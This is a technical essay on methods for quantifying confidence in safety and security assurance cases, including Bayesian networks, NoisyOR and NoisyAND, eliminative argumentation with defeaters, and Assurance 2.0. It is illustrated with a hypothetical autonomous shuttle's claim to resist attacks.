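Under pessimistic assumptions, the software passes every test if the oracle is wrong, and always passes verification if the specification is wrong. Even if the specification is correct, verification can reject perfect software or accept imperfect software. The failure rate may be exactly zero. Otherwise, it follows a distribution that depends on whether the specification is correct. The assessor has to supply 12 numbers in total.

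The testing leg relies on the oracle and the verification leg on the specification, so they have different weak points. But an engineer who derives the oracle from a wrong specification will probably get the oracle wrong too. Littlewood and Wright wanted to know how much this connection matters.

In the first example, verification never makes a mistake when the specification is correct. The assessor gives the specification an 80 percent chance of being correct. The software has a 50 percent chance of being perfect if the specification is correct and a 20 percent chance if it is wrong. If the software is imperfect, the probability that its failure rate exceeds one in a thousand demands is 0.368. The software then passes 4,602 tests and the verification.

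Suppose first that the oracle is always wrong when the specification is wrong. Both checks can then pass in two ways. Either the specification is correct and the software is perfect (probability 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4), or the specification is wrong and both checks pass automatically (probability 0.2). Software worse than the claim passes only in the second way, with probability 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.368 ≈ 0.059. The assessor's doubt is therefore 0.059 / 0.6 ≈ 0.098.

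Now suppose that the oracle is always correct when the specification is wrong. The tests then catch nearly all the bad software that verification lets through, and the doubt falls to 0.00022, more than 400 times smaller than before. The assessor can be 80 percent confident in the specification and 80 percent confident in the oracle in both cases, so the difference comes only from her belief about whether they fail together.

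Another example shows a second leg reducing doubt by almost two thirds. Verification alone leaves a doubt of 0.12, testing alone also leaves 0.12, and the two together leave 0.045. Multiplying the doubts, as if the legs were independent, would have given 0.014. Even the smaller improvement depends on an odd set of beliefs. In the table that Littlewood and Wright use, the oracle is correct 71 percent of the time when the specification is wrong but only 38 percent of the time when it is correct. (They give the covariance between the two as 0.075, but the table makes it minus 0.075.) Their formula makes it easy to try other beliefs while keeping the overall confidence in the specification and in the oracle unchanged:

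| Association between specification and oracle | Doubt, verification only | Doubt, testing only | Doubt, both legs |
|---|---|---|---|
| They tend to fail separately (the published example) | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.045 |
| Unrelated | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.069 |
| They tend to fail together | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.091 |

If the two assumptions tend to fail together, which is the more natural belief, the second leg removes only about a quarter of the doubt. In another of their examples with this kind of association, verification alone leaves a doubt of 0.12, testing alone leaves 0.074, and both leave 0.062, so adding verification to the tests achieves even less.

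The shuttle's threat model is something like a shared specification. If the redundancy analysts and the test suite's designers worked from the same list of attacks, an omission from the list would weaken both of their results.

### When good news lowers confidence

Littlewood and Wright also found cases in which a favourable result should make the assessor less confident. In one, she starts 99.6 percent sure that the failure rate is below one in a thousand. The software then passes 17,921 tests without a failure, and her confidence drops to 66.8 percent.

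She believed that the software was good but imperfect and would fail about once in 2,500 demands, which easily satisfies the claim. At that rate, it should have failed about seven times during the tests. Seeing no failures is therefore surprising, and an oracle that misses failures explains the result better than her original belief does. The probability that the oracle is wrong rises from 0.6 percent to 47 percent. In this example, a wrong oracle usually goes with a wrong specification, and software written to a wrong specification is very unreliable, so her confidence in the software also falls.

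Similarly, if a team of testers has found something on every other vehicle it has examined but finds nothing on the shuttle, an assessor might reasonably ask whether the testers' equipment was working.

A second favourable result can also undo some of the confidence gained from the first. In another example, the assessor starts at 80.0 percent confidence. Verification alone would raise this to 96.6 percent, and 10,006 clean tests alone would raise it to 99.96 percent, but both together raise it to only 96.7 percent. In this model, verification always succeeds when the specification is wrong, so a successful verification is partly evidence that the specification is wrong.

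This may not happen often in real assessments. Littlewood and Wright found these cases through a numerical search, and concede that some of the beliefs involved seem unlikely, such as near certainty that the specification is correct. Their pessimistic tables also strengthen the effect. They claim only that it might occur when experts assess real systems. They never found a case in which adding tests to a successful verification lowered confidence. If the claim is that the software never fails, they prove that clean tests can't lower confidence in it, because perfect software always passes in their model.

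C is closer to a claim of that kind than to one about a failure rate. A clean result lowers confidence in C only if a vulnerable shuttle is more likely than a secure one to produce it, which would be strange for most of the shuttle's evidence. The finding that assumptions can fail together is a more serious problem for C because it doesn't depend on unusual beliefs.

Most users of BBNs enter numbers into a program and read off a single answer. Even with a network of just six nodes, Littlewood and Wright found and understood the surprising results only because they had worked out the formulas. They describe this as a strong warning against naively trusting the usual numerical analysis.

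### A testing network and one of its cells

Bloomfield and Rushby adapted the testing half of that network in their December 2025 report. This is the example in which an incorrect system passes its tests 33.07 percent of the time, and 13.33 percent once the assessors have good evidence that the specification is testable. The network behind those figures begins with a specification that is correct with 99 percent probability. The system is correct 99 percent of the time if the specification is correct and 50 percent if it is not. The oracle is correct 95 percent of the time with a correct specification and 2 percent with an incorrect one. The last table gives the probability of passing the tests:

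| | Oracle correct | Oracle wrong |
|---|---|---|
| System correct | 100% | 50% |
| System incorrect | 5% | 30% |

Bloomfield and Rushby added a node for the testability of the specification because they thought the oracle would be difficult to assess directly. In their network, a correct specification is highly testable 95 percent of the time and an incorrect one 20 percent of the time. With a correct, highly testable specification, the oracle is correct 99 percent of the time. If the assessors insist on high testability before they start, the probability that a system that fails its tests is correct drops from 59 to 36 percent.

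The printed table can't produce the 33.07 percent, however. An incorrect system passes either 5 or 30 percent of the time, depending on the oracle, so the average can't be more than 30. The published results fit a value of about 86 percent in the last cell and the oracle's probabilities from the extended network. With the printed 30 percent, that network lets through about 14 percent of incorrect systems before the testability check and 8 percent after it. The check still helps, and the oracle is still a weak point. But changing the cell from 30 to about 86 percent more than doubles the most important figure in the example, while the final confidence stays above 99 percent, so a reader who looked only at the final confidence would miss the discrepancy.

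Bloomfield and Rushby value a network more for exploring "what-if" questions than for the numbers it produces. The answers show which relationships matter and which evidence to collect next. They recommend building a network only for steps of an argument where the supporting claims depend on each other in complicated ways. Where engineers often combine the same two kinds of evidence, Bloomfield and Rushby would prefer a separately justified theory of what that combination can detect.

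A network of almost the same shape could represent the shuttle's test suite, with the scoring software as the oracle. The equivalent of the testability check would be comparing the scoring with an independent measurement of when the shuttle registered each obstacle.

### NoisyOR and NoisyAND

A node's probability table doubles in size with each true-or-false parent, so a node with ten such parents needs 1,024 probabilities, more than any expert can sensibly supply. Hobbs and Lloyd (2012), in *The Application of Bayesian Belief Networks to Assurance Case Preparation*, suggested replacing the tables with two functions, NoisyOR and NoisyAND, which need only one number for each parent and one more for the node.

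Hobbs, Joyce and Lapenna (2025), in *Enhancing Sensitivity Analysis in a Safety Case Argument*, set out both functions. Let x_i be the confidence in the i-th supporting item and v_i its link strength, meaning how strongly the item would support the claim if it were true. NoisyOR is for items that each support the claim separately:

confidence = 1 − (1 − k) × (1 − x_1 v_1) × … × (1 − x_n v_n)

The number k is the leakage, which for NoisyOR is the confidence the claim would deserve without any of these items. In the paper's example, engineers want to show that an algorithm is correct. They are 90 percent confident in their test results, but these support the claim only weakly, with a link strength of 0.17. They also have a formal proof that would establish correctness if valid, with a link strength of 1, but no expert has checked it and they are only 50 percent confident in it. With no leakage,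 the combined confidence is 1 − 0.847 × 0.5, or about 58 percent. Making the test results certain would raise this by less than one percentage point. If a review raised confidence in the proof to 90 percent, the total would be about 92 percent, so the engineers should spend their time on the proof.

NoisyAND is for items that the claim needs all together, for example that the engineers have identified every hazard and dealt with each one:

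confidence = (1 − k) × [1 − (1 − x_1) v_1] × … × [1 − (1 − x_n) v_n]

In this case k is the doubt that would remain even if every item were certain.

The choice between NoisyOR and NoisyAND can matter more than any of the numbers. Suppose that each of the shuttle's four legs has a confidence of 82.6 percent, every link strength is 1 and there is no leakage. NoisyOR then gives 99.9 percent and NoisyAND gives 47 percent. NoisyOR treats each leg as able to establish all of C by itself, which the analysis of single-sensor failures can't do. NoisyAND would suit four legs that each dealt with a different part of C, but the shuttle's legs overlap, and there may be attacks that none of them covers. Both functions also multiply the items' contributions as if they were unrelated, so NoisyOR's figure is high for much the same reason as the shuttle's 99.8 percent.

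Hobbs and colleagues noticed a related problem in practice. After engineers had issued a safety case, somebody discovered that a piece of test equipment had been out of calibration. This cast doubt on every test that had used it, in many branches of the argument, but an argument drawn as a tree cannot connect those tests. Hobbs and colleagues therefore recorded who had produced and approved each item of evidence, when, and with what equipment. They tried this on a safety case for a train control system with 58 claims and 42 items of evidence. Their program flagged a reviewer who had approved a 29-page report within three hours of its submission. She had also approved almost all the other verification reports, and doubting her approvals reduced confidence in the top claim by 67.68 percent.

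An assessor could keep similar records for the shuttle. If the same consultant chose the attacks in the test suite and briefed the penetration testers, the assessor would want to know how much of her confidence relied on that consultant's ideas. The records only help with connections that somebody has thought to record.

### Networks copied from the argument

The maker already has a diagram of its argument and could generate a BBN from it. Denney, Pai and Habli did something close to this in *Towards Measurement of Confidence in Safety Cases*, for part of the safety case for an experimental NASA drone. The claim was that the autopilot correctly calculates the angle at which the wing meets the air. The support included wind-tunnel calibration of a sensor, an expert review of the formula and a proof that the program implements it.

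Each node in their network represents confidence in one part of the argument, on a five-step scale from very low to very high. For a node with parents, they use a bell-shaped distribution cut off at 0 and 1, centred on a weighted average of the parents' values. Confidence that the computation is correct, for instance, centres on

(100 × confidence in the proof + 100 × confidence in the specification) / 200

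The weights express how important each source of uncertainty is, and their sum determines the variance of the distribution, which is 1/200 here. This approach needs few numbers and can use both measurements and opinions. Denney and colleagues suggest that software could derive such networks from the argument diagram.

Bloomfield and Rushby object that the result has the complexity of a BBN without its main advantage. An argument diagram shows which claims support which others, but not whether two supporting claims rely on the same specification. A person has to recognise that dependence, because a program that copies the diagram can't put it into the network. Automatic conversion of the shuttle's case would give four separate branches leading to C, however much the evidence had in common.

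The objection seems right, and Denney and colleagues partly anticipate it. In a draft of their paper, they ask whether the conditional independence assumptions are valid and list dependence between argument legs as an obstacle to extending the method to a whole safety case. Averaging is also a problem, because strong support in one place can offset a fatal flaw in another. Graydon and Holloway (2016) built a counterexample of this kind in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*.

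Arguments also say nothing about what to believe when a supporting claim is false, although a full probability table requires an answer. If the redundancy analysis turned out to be wrong, how probable would C be? Nešić and colleagues consider such values difficult, and typically impossible, to estimate reliably. Their solution is to count only the case in which all the supporting claims are true:

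confidence in the conclusion ≥ P(conclusion | all supporting claims true) × P(all supporting claims true)

This gives a lower limit on confidence and avoids the cells of the table that are hardest to fill in. The assessor still needs the probability that all the supporting claims are true, which again depends on how the claims are related.

Some companies keep both kinds of diagram. BlackBerry QNX's *Experience with Assurance Case Preparation* describes an argument in Goal Structuring Notation for external auditors, who expect that format, and a BBN version to convince the company's own safety engineers.

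### Networks built for security

Security researchers began using Bayesian networks in about 2004, according to the survey *DAG-Based Attack and Defense Modeling* (2013). Many start from an attack tree, a diagram of the steps needed to reach an attacker's goal, and turn each step into a node. *Stochastic Simulation Techniques for Inference and Sensitivity Analysis of Bayesian Attack Graphs* (Matthews, Soudjani and van Moorsel, 2021) uses such networks to combine a scan for software vulnerabilities with a map of an organisation's computers. If defenders find signs of an intrusion, the probabilities change to show what the attacker may have reached.

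These networks estimate how far an attacker could get by using weaknesses that a scan has already found. The shuttle's assessor, who has four clean results, instead wants to know whether there is a weakness that nobody has found.

A few projects have tried to supply the numbers. *A Manual for the Cyber Security Modeling Language* (Holm, Ekstedt and colleagues, 2014) describes a tool with built-in quantitative relationships between attacks and defences, so users only have to describe their own systems. *Success Rate of Remote Code Execution Attacks* (Holm, Sommestad and colleagues, 2012) reports security experts' assessments of how three factors affect an attacker's chance of running code on a distant machine, and compares them with observations. *A Bayesian network model for likelihood estimations* (Holm, Korman and Ekstedt, 2015) estimates how likely somebody is to acquire a critical software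 vulnerability and the means to exploit it. This is closer to the assessor's question because it concerns weaknesses that an attacker might yet obtain, but a roadside object can deceive a camera without exploiting a software vulnerability of the usual kind.

Other networks resemble the shuttle's in form. *Trust-Based Security Level Evaluation Using Bayesian Belief Networks* combines information from sources that the evaluator trusts to different degrees, which would suit an assessor who trusted the hired testers more than the maker's own engineers. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (2025) builds a network to judge whether the evidence in a safety argument is good enough, with nodes for the suitability of the data, the robustness of the model and the coverage of the tests. Some of the dependencies come from a fault tree, a diagram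 of how failures combine to cause an accident. The fault tree adds information about common causes that the argument alone might lack, but only those the analysts have already identified.

No published network seems to combine penetration tests, attack suites, redundancy analysis and service records into confidence that a perception system resists attack. An assessor could draw one in an afternoon, but to fill in its tables she would need to know how often a competent team misses a weakness that a vehicle has, and how often a test suite misses the same weakness. She would use the first figure to weigh a clean penetration test and the second to work out how much the suite adds to it.

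## Eliminative argumentation: confidence from doubts removed

Eliminative argumentation bases confidence in a claim on how many reasons for doubting it an assessor can rule out. Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein (2012), in *Toward a Theory of Assurance Case Confidence*, call each reason for doubt a defeater and hold that confidence grows only when somebody shows that a defeater is false. An assessor can list and try to rule out her reasons for doubting the results of the test suite and the penetration testers even if she cannot estimate how often both would miss the same weakness.

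### Removing doubts instead of collecting successes

The method rests on eliminative induction, a principle that comes from Francis Bacon, who in 1620 derided conclusions based on lists of positive instances. The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen worked it out in detail. Graydon (2016), in *Defining Baconian Probability for Use in Assurance Argumentation*, recounts one of Cohen's illustrations, Karl von Frisch's study of whether bees can tell colours apart. Bees returned to sugar that von Frisch had placed on blue cardboard. Watching them return another hundred times would not have ruled out that they were following a smell, so he varied the smell, the shape of the food source and other conditions.

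The shuttle's 4,602 clean trials have the same limitation, since repeating them would not remove any doubt about which attacks the suite contains. Goodenough and colleagues say that if 15,000 clean tests eliminate a doubt, 30,000 give no more confidence. In a follow-up paper, *Eliminative Induction*, Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein call a successful test "by itself, meaningless" until somebody says which doubt it removes.

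Their "confidence" is therefore a count of the doubts removed, not the probability that a claim is true. Their example is a program made of four blocks of code, each with a one in a thousand chance of containing a gross error. Before any testing, the chance that the program has no such error is 99.6 percent. One successful test that runs three of the blocks raises it only to 99.9 percent, which looks like little progress, although the test has removed three of the four reasons for doubt. They find the count more informative. An authority deciding about the shuttle would probably want the probability as well, and Goodenough and colleagues concede that people want to know how likely a claim such as "the system is safe" is to be true. They suggest writing the probability into the claim and then looking for reasons to doubt the new claim.

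### Three types of defeater

A rebutting defeater contradicts the claim itself, so if the defeater is true, the claim is false. An example for C is "an outsider can afford an object that hides a pedestrian from all three sensors".

An undermining defeater is a reason to doubt the evidence. For example, the scoring software may have counted late detections as passes. That would make the test result weaker evidence for C, but C might still be true.

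An undercutting defeater is a doubt about the inference from the evidence to the claim. Suppose every trial was sound and correctly scored, but the suite omitted an attack that an outsider could carry out. The shuttle might resist that attack too, so C is not refuted, but the trials no longer justify believing C.

Goodenough and colleagues give the example of an argument that Tweety can fly because Tweety is a bird. The argument fails if Tweety is a penguin (rebutting), if Tweety is really a bat (undermining), or if Tweety's species can fly but Tweety is still too young to (undercutting).

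### From a claim to a list of specific doubts

Goodenough and colleagues illustrate the method with the claim that a medical device's keypad markings are unambiguous. The analyst first asks what would show the claim to be false. Experts might find an ambiguity, or users might make mistakes because of one. She counters these doubts with a design review that found no ambiguities and logs that show no user errors.

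She then writes down the rule that connects each piece of evidence to the claim, such as "if a review finds no ambiguities, the markings are unambiguous". Most arguments leave these rules unstated. She asks when each rule would fail and how each piece of evidence could be wrong. The experts might have reviewed an old design or followed a poor procedure. The logs might be inaccurate, or cover too few trials, atypical users or atypical conditions. These six specific doubts replace the two general ones.

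She could go on like this forever, but in practice she stops when the answer to a doubt is so obvious that further argument would add nothing. In the example she eliminates four of the six doubts, leaving the possibility that the users or the conditions were untypical. The finished diagram, called a confidence map, shows a reviewer which doubts she considered and where work remains.

Sometimes a doubt turns out to be justified. Goodenough and colleagues say that if a system fails in the cold, its makers can repair it or restrict the claim to temperatures above freezing. *Confidence About Evidence and Its Role in an Argument* (Goodenough, 2015) adds that they can challenge the unfavourable evidence, or accept it and "uneliminate" a defeater they had crossed off. For instance, if a researcher announced a working attack on the shuttle, the maker might show that the attack costs more than €10,000.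 If the maker could not show this, it would have to repair the shuttle or narrow C.

### The shuttle's list

An assessor who applied the method to the four evidence items might begin with these nine defeaters. As before, the details are invented.

| Evidence item | Defeater | Type | What would eliminate it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penetration test | An attack from the first test still works | Rebutting | The clean retest | Eliminated |
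| Penetration test | An outsider could achieve more with €10,000 than the testers did in the agreed days | Undercutting | A second team with months to practise on its own sensors | Remains |
| Test suite | The shuttle misses an obstacle in at least one of the 4,602 trials | Rebutting | The trial results | Eliminated |
| Test suite | The engineers tested different software from the software on the road | Undermining | Matching version records | Eliminated |
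| Test suite | The scoring counts late detections as passes | Undermining | Independent timing of detections on a track | Eliminated |
| Redundancy analysis | The analysts' table does not match the fusion software as built | Undermining | Switching off each sensor in turn on a track | Eliminated |
| Redundancy analysis | One attack can mislead two sensors at once | Undercutting | Trials of attacks aimed at several sensors | Remains |
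| Service records | Nobody capable tried to attack a shuttle that year | Undercutting | A public reward for working attacks, with a record of who tried | Remains |
| Service records | An attack could leave no trace in the logs | Undermining | Staged attacks that the analysts do not know about | Remains |

A tenth defeater concerns all four items. Suppose the assessor learns that they all rely on one catalogue of attacks, compiled by a consultant. The suite's designers turned the catalogue into trials, and the penetration testers took their scope from it. The redundancy analysts considered the sensor failures that the catalogued attacks would cause, and the operator set the logs to record the symptoms of those attacks. The defeater is that the catalogue omits an attack that an outsider could carry out.

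This undercuts every leg. All four reports could be accurate and still leave the omitted attack unexamined, so none could make up for the gap in another. More trials, a longer contract with the same scope or a second year of the same monitoring would not help. A team that drew up its own list without seeing the catalogue could reduce the doubt but not eliminate it, because its list might have gaps too. If the authority approves the shuttle anyway, it knowingly accepts the possible omission as a residual doubt.

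### The score and the shared defeater

Goodenough and colleagues summarise a list like this as a Baconian probability, written *i*|*n*, which means that the analyst has eliminated *i* of the *n* defeaters she identified. A score of 0|10 would mean that nobody had yet removed a reason for doubting C, not that C is false. A score of 10|10 would mean that no identified doubt remained. Unlike a fraction, 5|10 can't be reduced to 1|2, because that would mean one doubt remained instead of five.

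The shuttle scores 5|10. Scored separately, with the possible gap in the catalogue included each time, the penetration test gets 1|3, the test suite 3|4, the redundancy analysis 1|3 and the service records 0|3. These add up to 5|13, but Goodenough and colleagues count a shared defeater only once when they combine parts of an argument. If two supporting claims score *i*|*m* and *j*|*n* and share no defeaters, the claim above them scores (*i* + *j*)|(*m* + *n*), before adding any defeaters that apply to it alone. If they do share defeaters, the duplicates are subtracted. Here the gap is counted four times, so removing three duplicates leaves 5|10.

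The gap in the catalogue is a single doubt, so counting it four times would be wrong. But counting it once gives it the same weight as the doubt about version records, which affects only the test suite. If the maker eliminated every other doubt on the list, the shuttle would score 9|10 even though all four legs still depended on the consultant's catalogue. The list makes this shared weakness easier to see than a network without the right arrows would, but the score does not reflect it.

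### Graydon's objection to the arithmetic

Graydon objects that Cohen never meant these grades as counts. In Cohen's scheme, researchers in a field list the circumstances most likely to upset a certain kind of hypothesis, in order of importance. The first test varies the first circumstance, the second test varies the first two, and so on. A hypothesis that passes the fourth test has therefore survived everything that a hypothesis stopped at the third has, and more. The grades are ranks that show which hypothesis has better support but not by how much, so adding or dividing them makes no sense. Cohen also thought that intermediate grades from different fields could not be compared.

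Goodenough and colleagues dropped the ordering and the cumulative tests, so a score of 5|10 doesn't identify which five of the ten doubts were removed, and they may have been the trivial ones. Graydon gives two example defeaters for a software test report. The engineers may have tested the wrong version, or a random memory error may have corrupted the report while somebody was typing it. The second is absurdly unlikely, but it counts for as much as the first.

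The score also depends on how finely an analyst divides her doubts, as Goodenough and colleagues noticed. In their four-block program, the successful test removes three of four doubts if the analyst counts blocks and one of two if she counts paths. One doubt remains either way. For the shuttle, an engineer might check the version records of ten software modules and list a defeater for each rather than one for all ten. The score would rise from 5|10 to 14|19 without any new evidence.

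The effect gets worse if someone converts the score into a probability. Graydon discusses a proposal by Duan and colleagues to use the numbers of eliminated and remaining doubts as the two parameters of a beta distribution, a standard curve for uncertainty about a proportion. Its mean is the number of eliminated doubts divided by the total, so splitting the version check would raise the shuttle's mean from 0.50 to 0.74.

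Graydon does not reject the search for defeaters. He allows that the count might be useful in practice if most defeaters were similarly important, but he knows of no evidence that they are. He recommends renaming the measure and telling readers that nobody has validated it.

### The reply and a change of practice

In a 2013 paper that Graydon quotes, the proponents had already answered part of this. They agree that defeaters differ in importance but say that developers would not pad the list with trivial doubts, just as they would not pad a safety case with negligible hazards. They also advise readers to look at the remaining doubts rather than the score. Graydon replies that two honest analysts can still divide the same doubts differently. He seems right, and the advice to read the remaining doubts is sensible because it makes the score almost unnecessary.

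Two of the three proponents later took a different approach in *Incremental Assurance Through Eliminative Argumentation* (Diemert, Goodenough and colleagues, 2023), which grades confidence that a doubt has been resolved as unknown, low, moderate or high. The analyst writes a rule for which combination of evidence earns which grade, and explains why. In a small example, the doubt is that a sorting routine contains a defect. Code inspection and unit tests together earn moderate confidence, and a formal proof would raise it to high. The proof doesn't exist yet, but the argument already has a place for it, which is what "incremental" refers to. The maker can present the case now, along with a plan for strengthening it.

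Their larger example comes from air traffic control, where two aircraft using the same identification code could confuse the controllers' software. Part of the evidence is a set of simulations, and one doubt is whether these covered enough operating conditions. The simulations were based on real operations, which justifies only low confidence that they did. An analysis showing that they cover the known hazardous scenarios would raise this confidence to high, but that analysis is not yet available. The low confidence also limits confidence in the claims that the simulations support, so the analysts cannot claim high confidence that the system catches duplicate codes in time.

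For the shuttle, an assessor might write that one team's clean retest gives low confidence that the doubt about better-equipped outsiders has been removed, and that a clean retest by a second, independent team would raise it to moderate. A colleague could challenge that rule more easily than a bare 5|10. Diemert and colleagues leave open how much remaining doubt a rule should allow, and the grades still depend on engineering judgement.

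In *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby (2024) use defeaters mainly as temporary challenges to a positive argument, rather than building the whole argument from doubts. Developers must resolve these challenges before the case is complete.

### Experience with real systems

The practical reason for starting from doubt is to counter confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence of what one already believes. Diemert and colleagues cite the Nimrod, a military aircraft that crashed in Afghanistan in 2006. Investigators found that the people who prepared its safety case had assumed it was "safe anyway" because the fleet had flown for 30 years. The shuttle's year without a confirmed attack could easily lead people to make the same assumption.

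Between 2010 and 2016, BlackBerry QNX prepared six assurance cases for its operating system, all of which satisfied the auditors. For the 2018 certification, it used eliminative argumentation and found more than twenty problems that the earlier cases had missed. Some were trivial, but others needed changes that took time, and the company sent its certification body thirteen formal requests explaining how it would deal with them.

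One problem concerned an automatic check that programmers had to publish with every code change. When engineers preparing the earlier cases asked whether people followed this rule, the answer was yes. When they asked whether anybody could think of a time when people had not, some programmers said the check was sometimes missing after a reviewer had sent code back for correction. This had worried them for a while, but they had never had a suitable occasion to mention it. An assessor of the shuttle could ask the penetration testers the same kind of question, such as which attack they would have tried with another month.

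This is a company's account of its own work, and a seventh look at the product might have turned up new problems whatever the method. BlackBerry QNX says that ordinary audits could have found the examples it describes, although six attempts had not. The company also stopped preparing a separate Bayesian network for its engineers, because they found the new argument convincing without one.

*Assessing the Usefulness of Assurance Cases* (Viger, Joyce and colleagues, 2025) gives firmer figures. The team used public documents to build an eliminative argument for the protection system of the Large Hadron Collider, CERN's particle accelerator. This system has to extract the particle beams safely before they damage the machine. The argument has 506 nodes, 105 of them defeaters, and took 91.9 working days to build. Three senior CERN experts confirmed all 102 defeaters that the team had considered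 relevant, including ten that the public documents did not cover in detail. The experts also identified six relevant doubts that the team had missed, dismissed or written down as claims. The team therefore reports a precision of 1 and a recall of 102/108, or 0.94.

The recall figure compares the team's list with what three experts thought of while reading it, so a doubt that occurred to nobody is missing from both the 102 and the 108. Viger and colleagues expect lower figures for less mature systems, since the collider was already operating and well documented. The study does not compare the method with any other.

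The work on the collider also suggests that defeaters help people notice connections between branches of an argument. Four engineers each wrote the argument for one subsystem. One claim was that certain components would safely absorb the beam, and a defeater was that they might not if the beam was abnormally dense. Those components could not control the density, but another subsystem monitored it. The team found six such links, all of them beneath defeaters.

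### Defeaters written by language models

People who have worked on a system for years may have stopped noticing its weaknesses, so several groups have asked language models to suggest doubts. Most of these groups build on eliminative argumentation, according to *LLMs as Judges* (2025). Viger and colleagues argue that the task suits models that sometimes invent things, because an invented doubt mostly wastes an engineer's time, whereas invented evidence creates false confidence. In related work on six assurance cases, they found that engineers considered a wider range of doubts when they had a model's suggestions.

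Judging the suggestions is harder than producing them. Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner (2026), in *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters*, analysed 172 defeaters that GPT-4 had written for the collider case and for a car's adaptive cruise control. Two reviewers had marked each defeater from 0 to 2 on how well it stated the flaw, its location and the reason for concern. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, ranged from −0.02 to 0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. On the reasons given in the cruise control defeaters, the reviewers agreed in 42 of 75 cases, slightly fewer than chance would predict.

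Rohlinger and colleagues then trained a program to do the marking and tested it on defeaters that the reviewers had disagreed about. They report an average F1 score, a combined measure of precision and recall, of about 0.84 out of 1. They seem to have counted a mark as correct if it matched either reviewer's. Against one reviewer at a time, the program scored between 0.43 and 0.69. It also gave the top mark to 47 of 50 descriptions of flaws in the collider defeaters. When one reviewer gives a 1 and the other a 2, a program that nearly always gives a 2 will match one of them, so the 0.84 is weak evidence that this program can recognise a good defeater.

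GPT-4 is also an old model, and current ones may well write better defeaters. But the marks measure whether a doubt is specific and reasonable, not whether it is new. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) describes the coverage of such approaches as limited. Viger and colleagues cite other groups' findings that models are good at producing defeaters similar to those people had already found, but the shuttle's assessor most needs the doubts that people missed.

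When defeaters are easy to generate, the score is also easier to abuse. A maker could ask a model for a hundred minor doubts, eliminate all of them in an afternoon and report 105|110. Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026) warn in *Defeater Cards* that poor documentation lets people game audits and project false confidence. They drew on 46 publications to derive 16 requirements for recording a defeater, including who proposed it, what expertise they had, how they found it, how serious it is and what risk remains after the response. They have tried the cards on only two cases. Even simple cards for the shuttle would show whether all ten doubts came from people who had read the consultant's catalogue.

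### Doubts that nobody has thought of

Goodenough and colleagues accept that no list of defeaters is complete. Their confidence maps therefore include an undercutting defeater for the possibility that the analyst has missed a relevant problem. She can support the claim that her list is complete by describing how she searched and who helped her, but Diemert and colleagues expect some doubt to remain however good the search was.

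The score doesn't show how large that doubt is. "Somebody may have overlooked an attack" counts as one defeater, whether the search took an afternoon or a year. A more thorough search can even make a product look worse. If the assessor thinks of another doubt about the shuttle and can't eliminate it, the score goes from 5|10 to 5|11, even though C is no less likely to be true than before and she now understands the shuttle better.

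The problem is more serious for attacks than for accidental failures. At CERN, the reviewers knew from years of operation how the protection system tends to fail, and an accidental failure does not become more likely because nobody listed it. But an adaptive attacker has good reason to look for whatever the maker left out. The shuttle's assessor can record that possibility as a residual doubt, but she still has to estimate a probability to decide how much it should lower her confidence in C.

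## Assurance 2.0: soundness first, then a number

An eliminative argument leaves the shuttle's assessor with a list of doubts but no probability. Assurance 2.0 provides both, in a fixed order. Bloomfield and Rushby first check that the argument for a claim is logically sound, then challenge it with defeaters, then judge whether the remaining doubts are small enough to accept. Developers may move back and forth between these checks while they build the case, but the probability is meaningful only after the case has passed all of them. Bloomfield and Rushby calculate it last because a calculation can hide a broken step in the argument, which was one of Graydon and Holloway's complaints about other methods.

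### An argument without gaps

An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are true. It is sound if it is valid and its premises are true. Most assurance arguments are looser, requiring only that the subclaims strongly suggest the claim above them. In their 2024 paper, Bloomfield and Rushby insist that every reasoning step be valid. If the subclaims and the sideclaim don't guarantee the parent claim, something is missing from the step, and it could involve a safety flaw.

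Evidence can't guarantee a claim in this way. Assessors therefore weigh each item of evidence and, if it has enough weight, accept the useful claim they draw from it as a premise. This keeps the uncertainty in the evidence, where people can examine it, rather than spreading it through the reasoning.

The shuttle may have passed four kinds of examination, but it doesn't follow that no attack works. The maker could instead claim that the shuttle resists every attack on a list, and add a sideclaim that the list covers every attack an outsider could carry out within the budget. C follows from these two claims, so the inference is valid. But the maker now has to defend the sideclaim, which is much harder.

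If a defeater is unanswered or turns out to be true, the claim it challenges becomes "unsupported", and so does every claim that depends on it, up to the top of the argument. An unsupported claim may still be true. Five of the ten doubts on the shuttle assessor's list remain, so under these rules C is unsupported and she does not go on to assign it a number. The maker can answer the five doubts, change the shuttle, narrow C, or ask the authority to accept some of the doubts as residual.

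### A verdict that new information would not change

Bloomfield and Rushby also want the argument to be indefeasible. *The Indefeasibility Criterion for Assurance Cases* (Rushby, 2020) takes this standard from epistemology, the philosophy of knowledge. An argument is indefeasible if no new information would make people give up the belief it supports or, more realistically, if they cannot think of any that would.

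Rushby explains the need for it with an example from Bertrand Russell. Alice looks at a clock that shows two o'clock and believes it. She is right, but only by luck, because the clock stopped exactly twelve hours earlier. She has a reason for her belief, but she would no longer trust it if somebody told her the clock had stopped. The shuttle's assessor could be in a similar position. C may well be true, and four clean reports look like a good reason to believe it, but she would reconsider if she learned that all four rely on one consultant's catalogue.

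Developers can also use indefeasibility to decide when to stop. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, a case is finished when its developers have considered all reasonable doubts thoroughly enough to be confident that no remaining doubt could change the decision. This doesn't require certainty, since some doubts may remain as long as people know about them and have good grounds for thinking they don't matter.

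Rushby distinguishes two ways evidence can fall short. Graduated defeaters are doubts that engineers can reduce with more work, such as the doubt that testing always leaves because it covers only a sample of what could happen. Noetic defeaters are fundamental errors or omissions, such as a test oracle that cannot distinguish a pass from a failure, which makes the tests worthless however many there are. Developers should manage graduated defeaters and eliminate noetic ones. The doubt left by the limited number of trials in the shuttle's test suite is graduated. An attack missing from the catalogue is closer to a noetic defeater, since no number of trials would reveal it.

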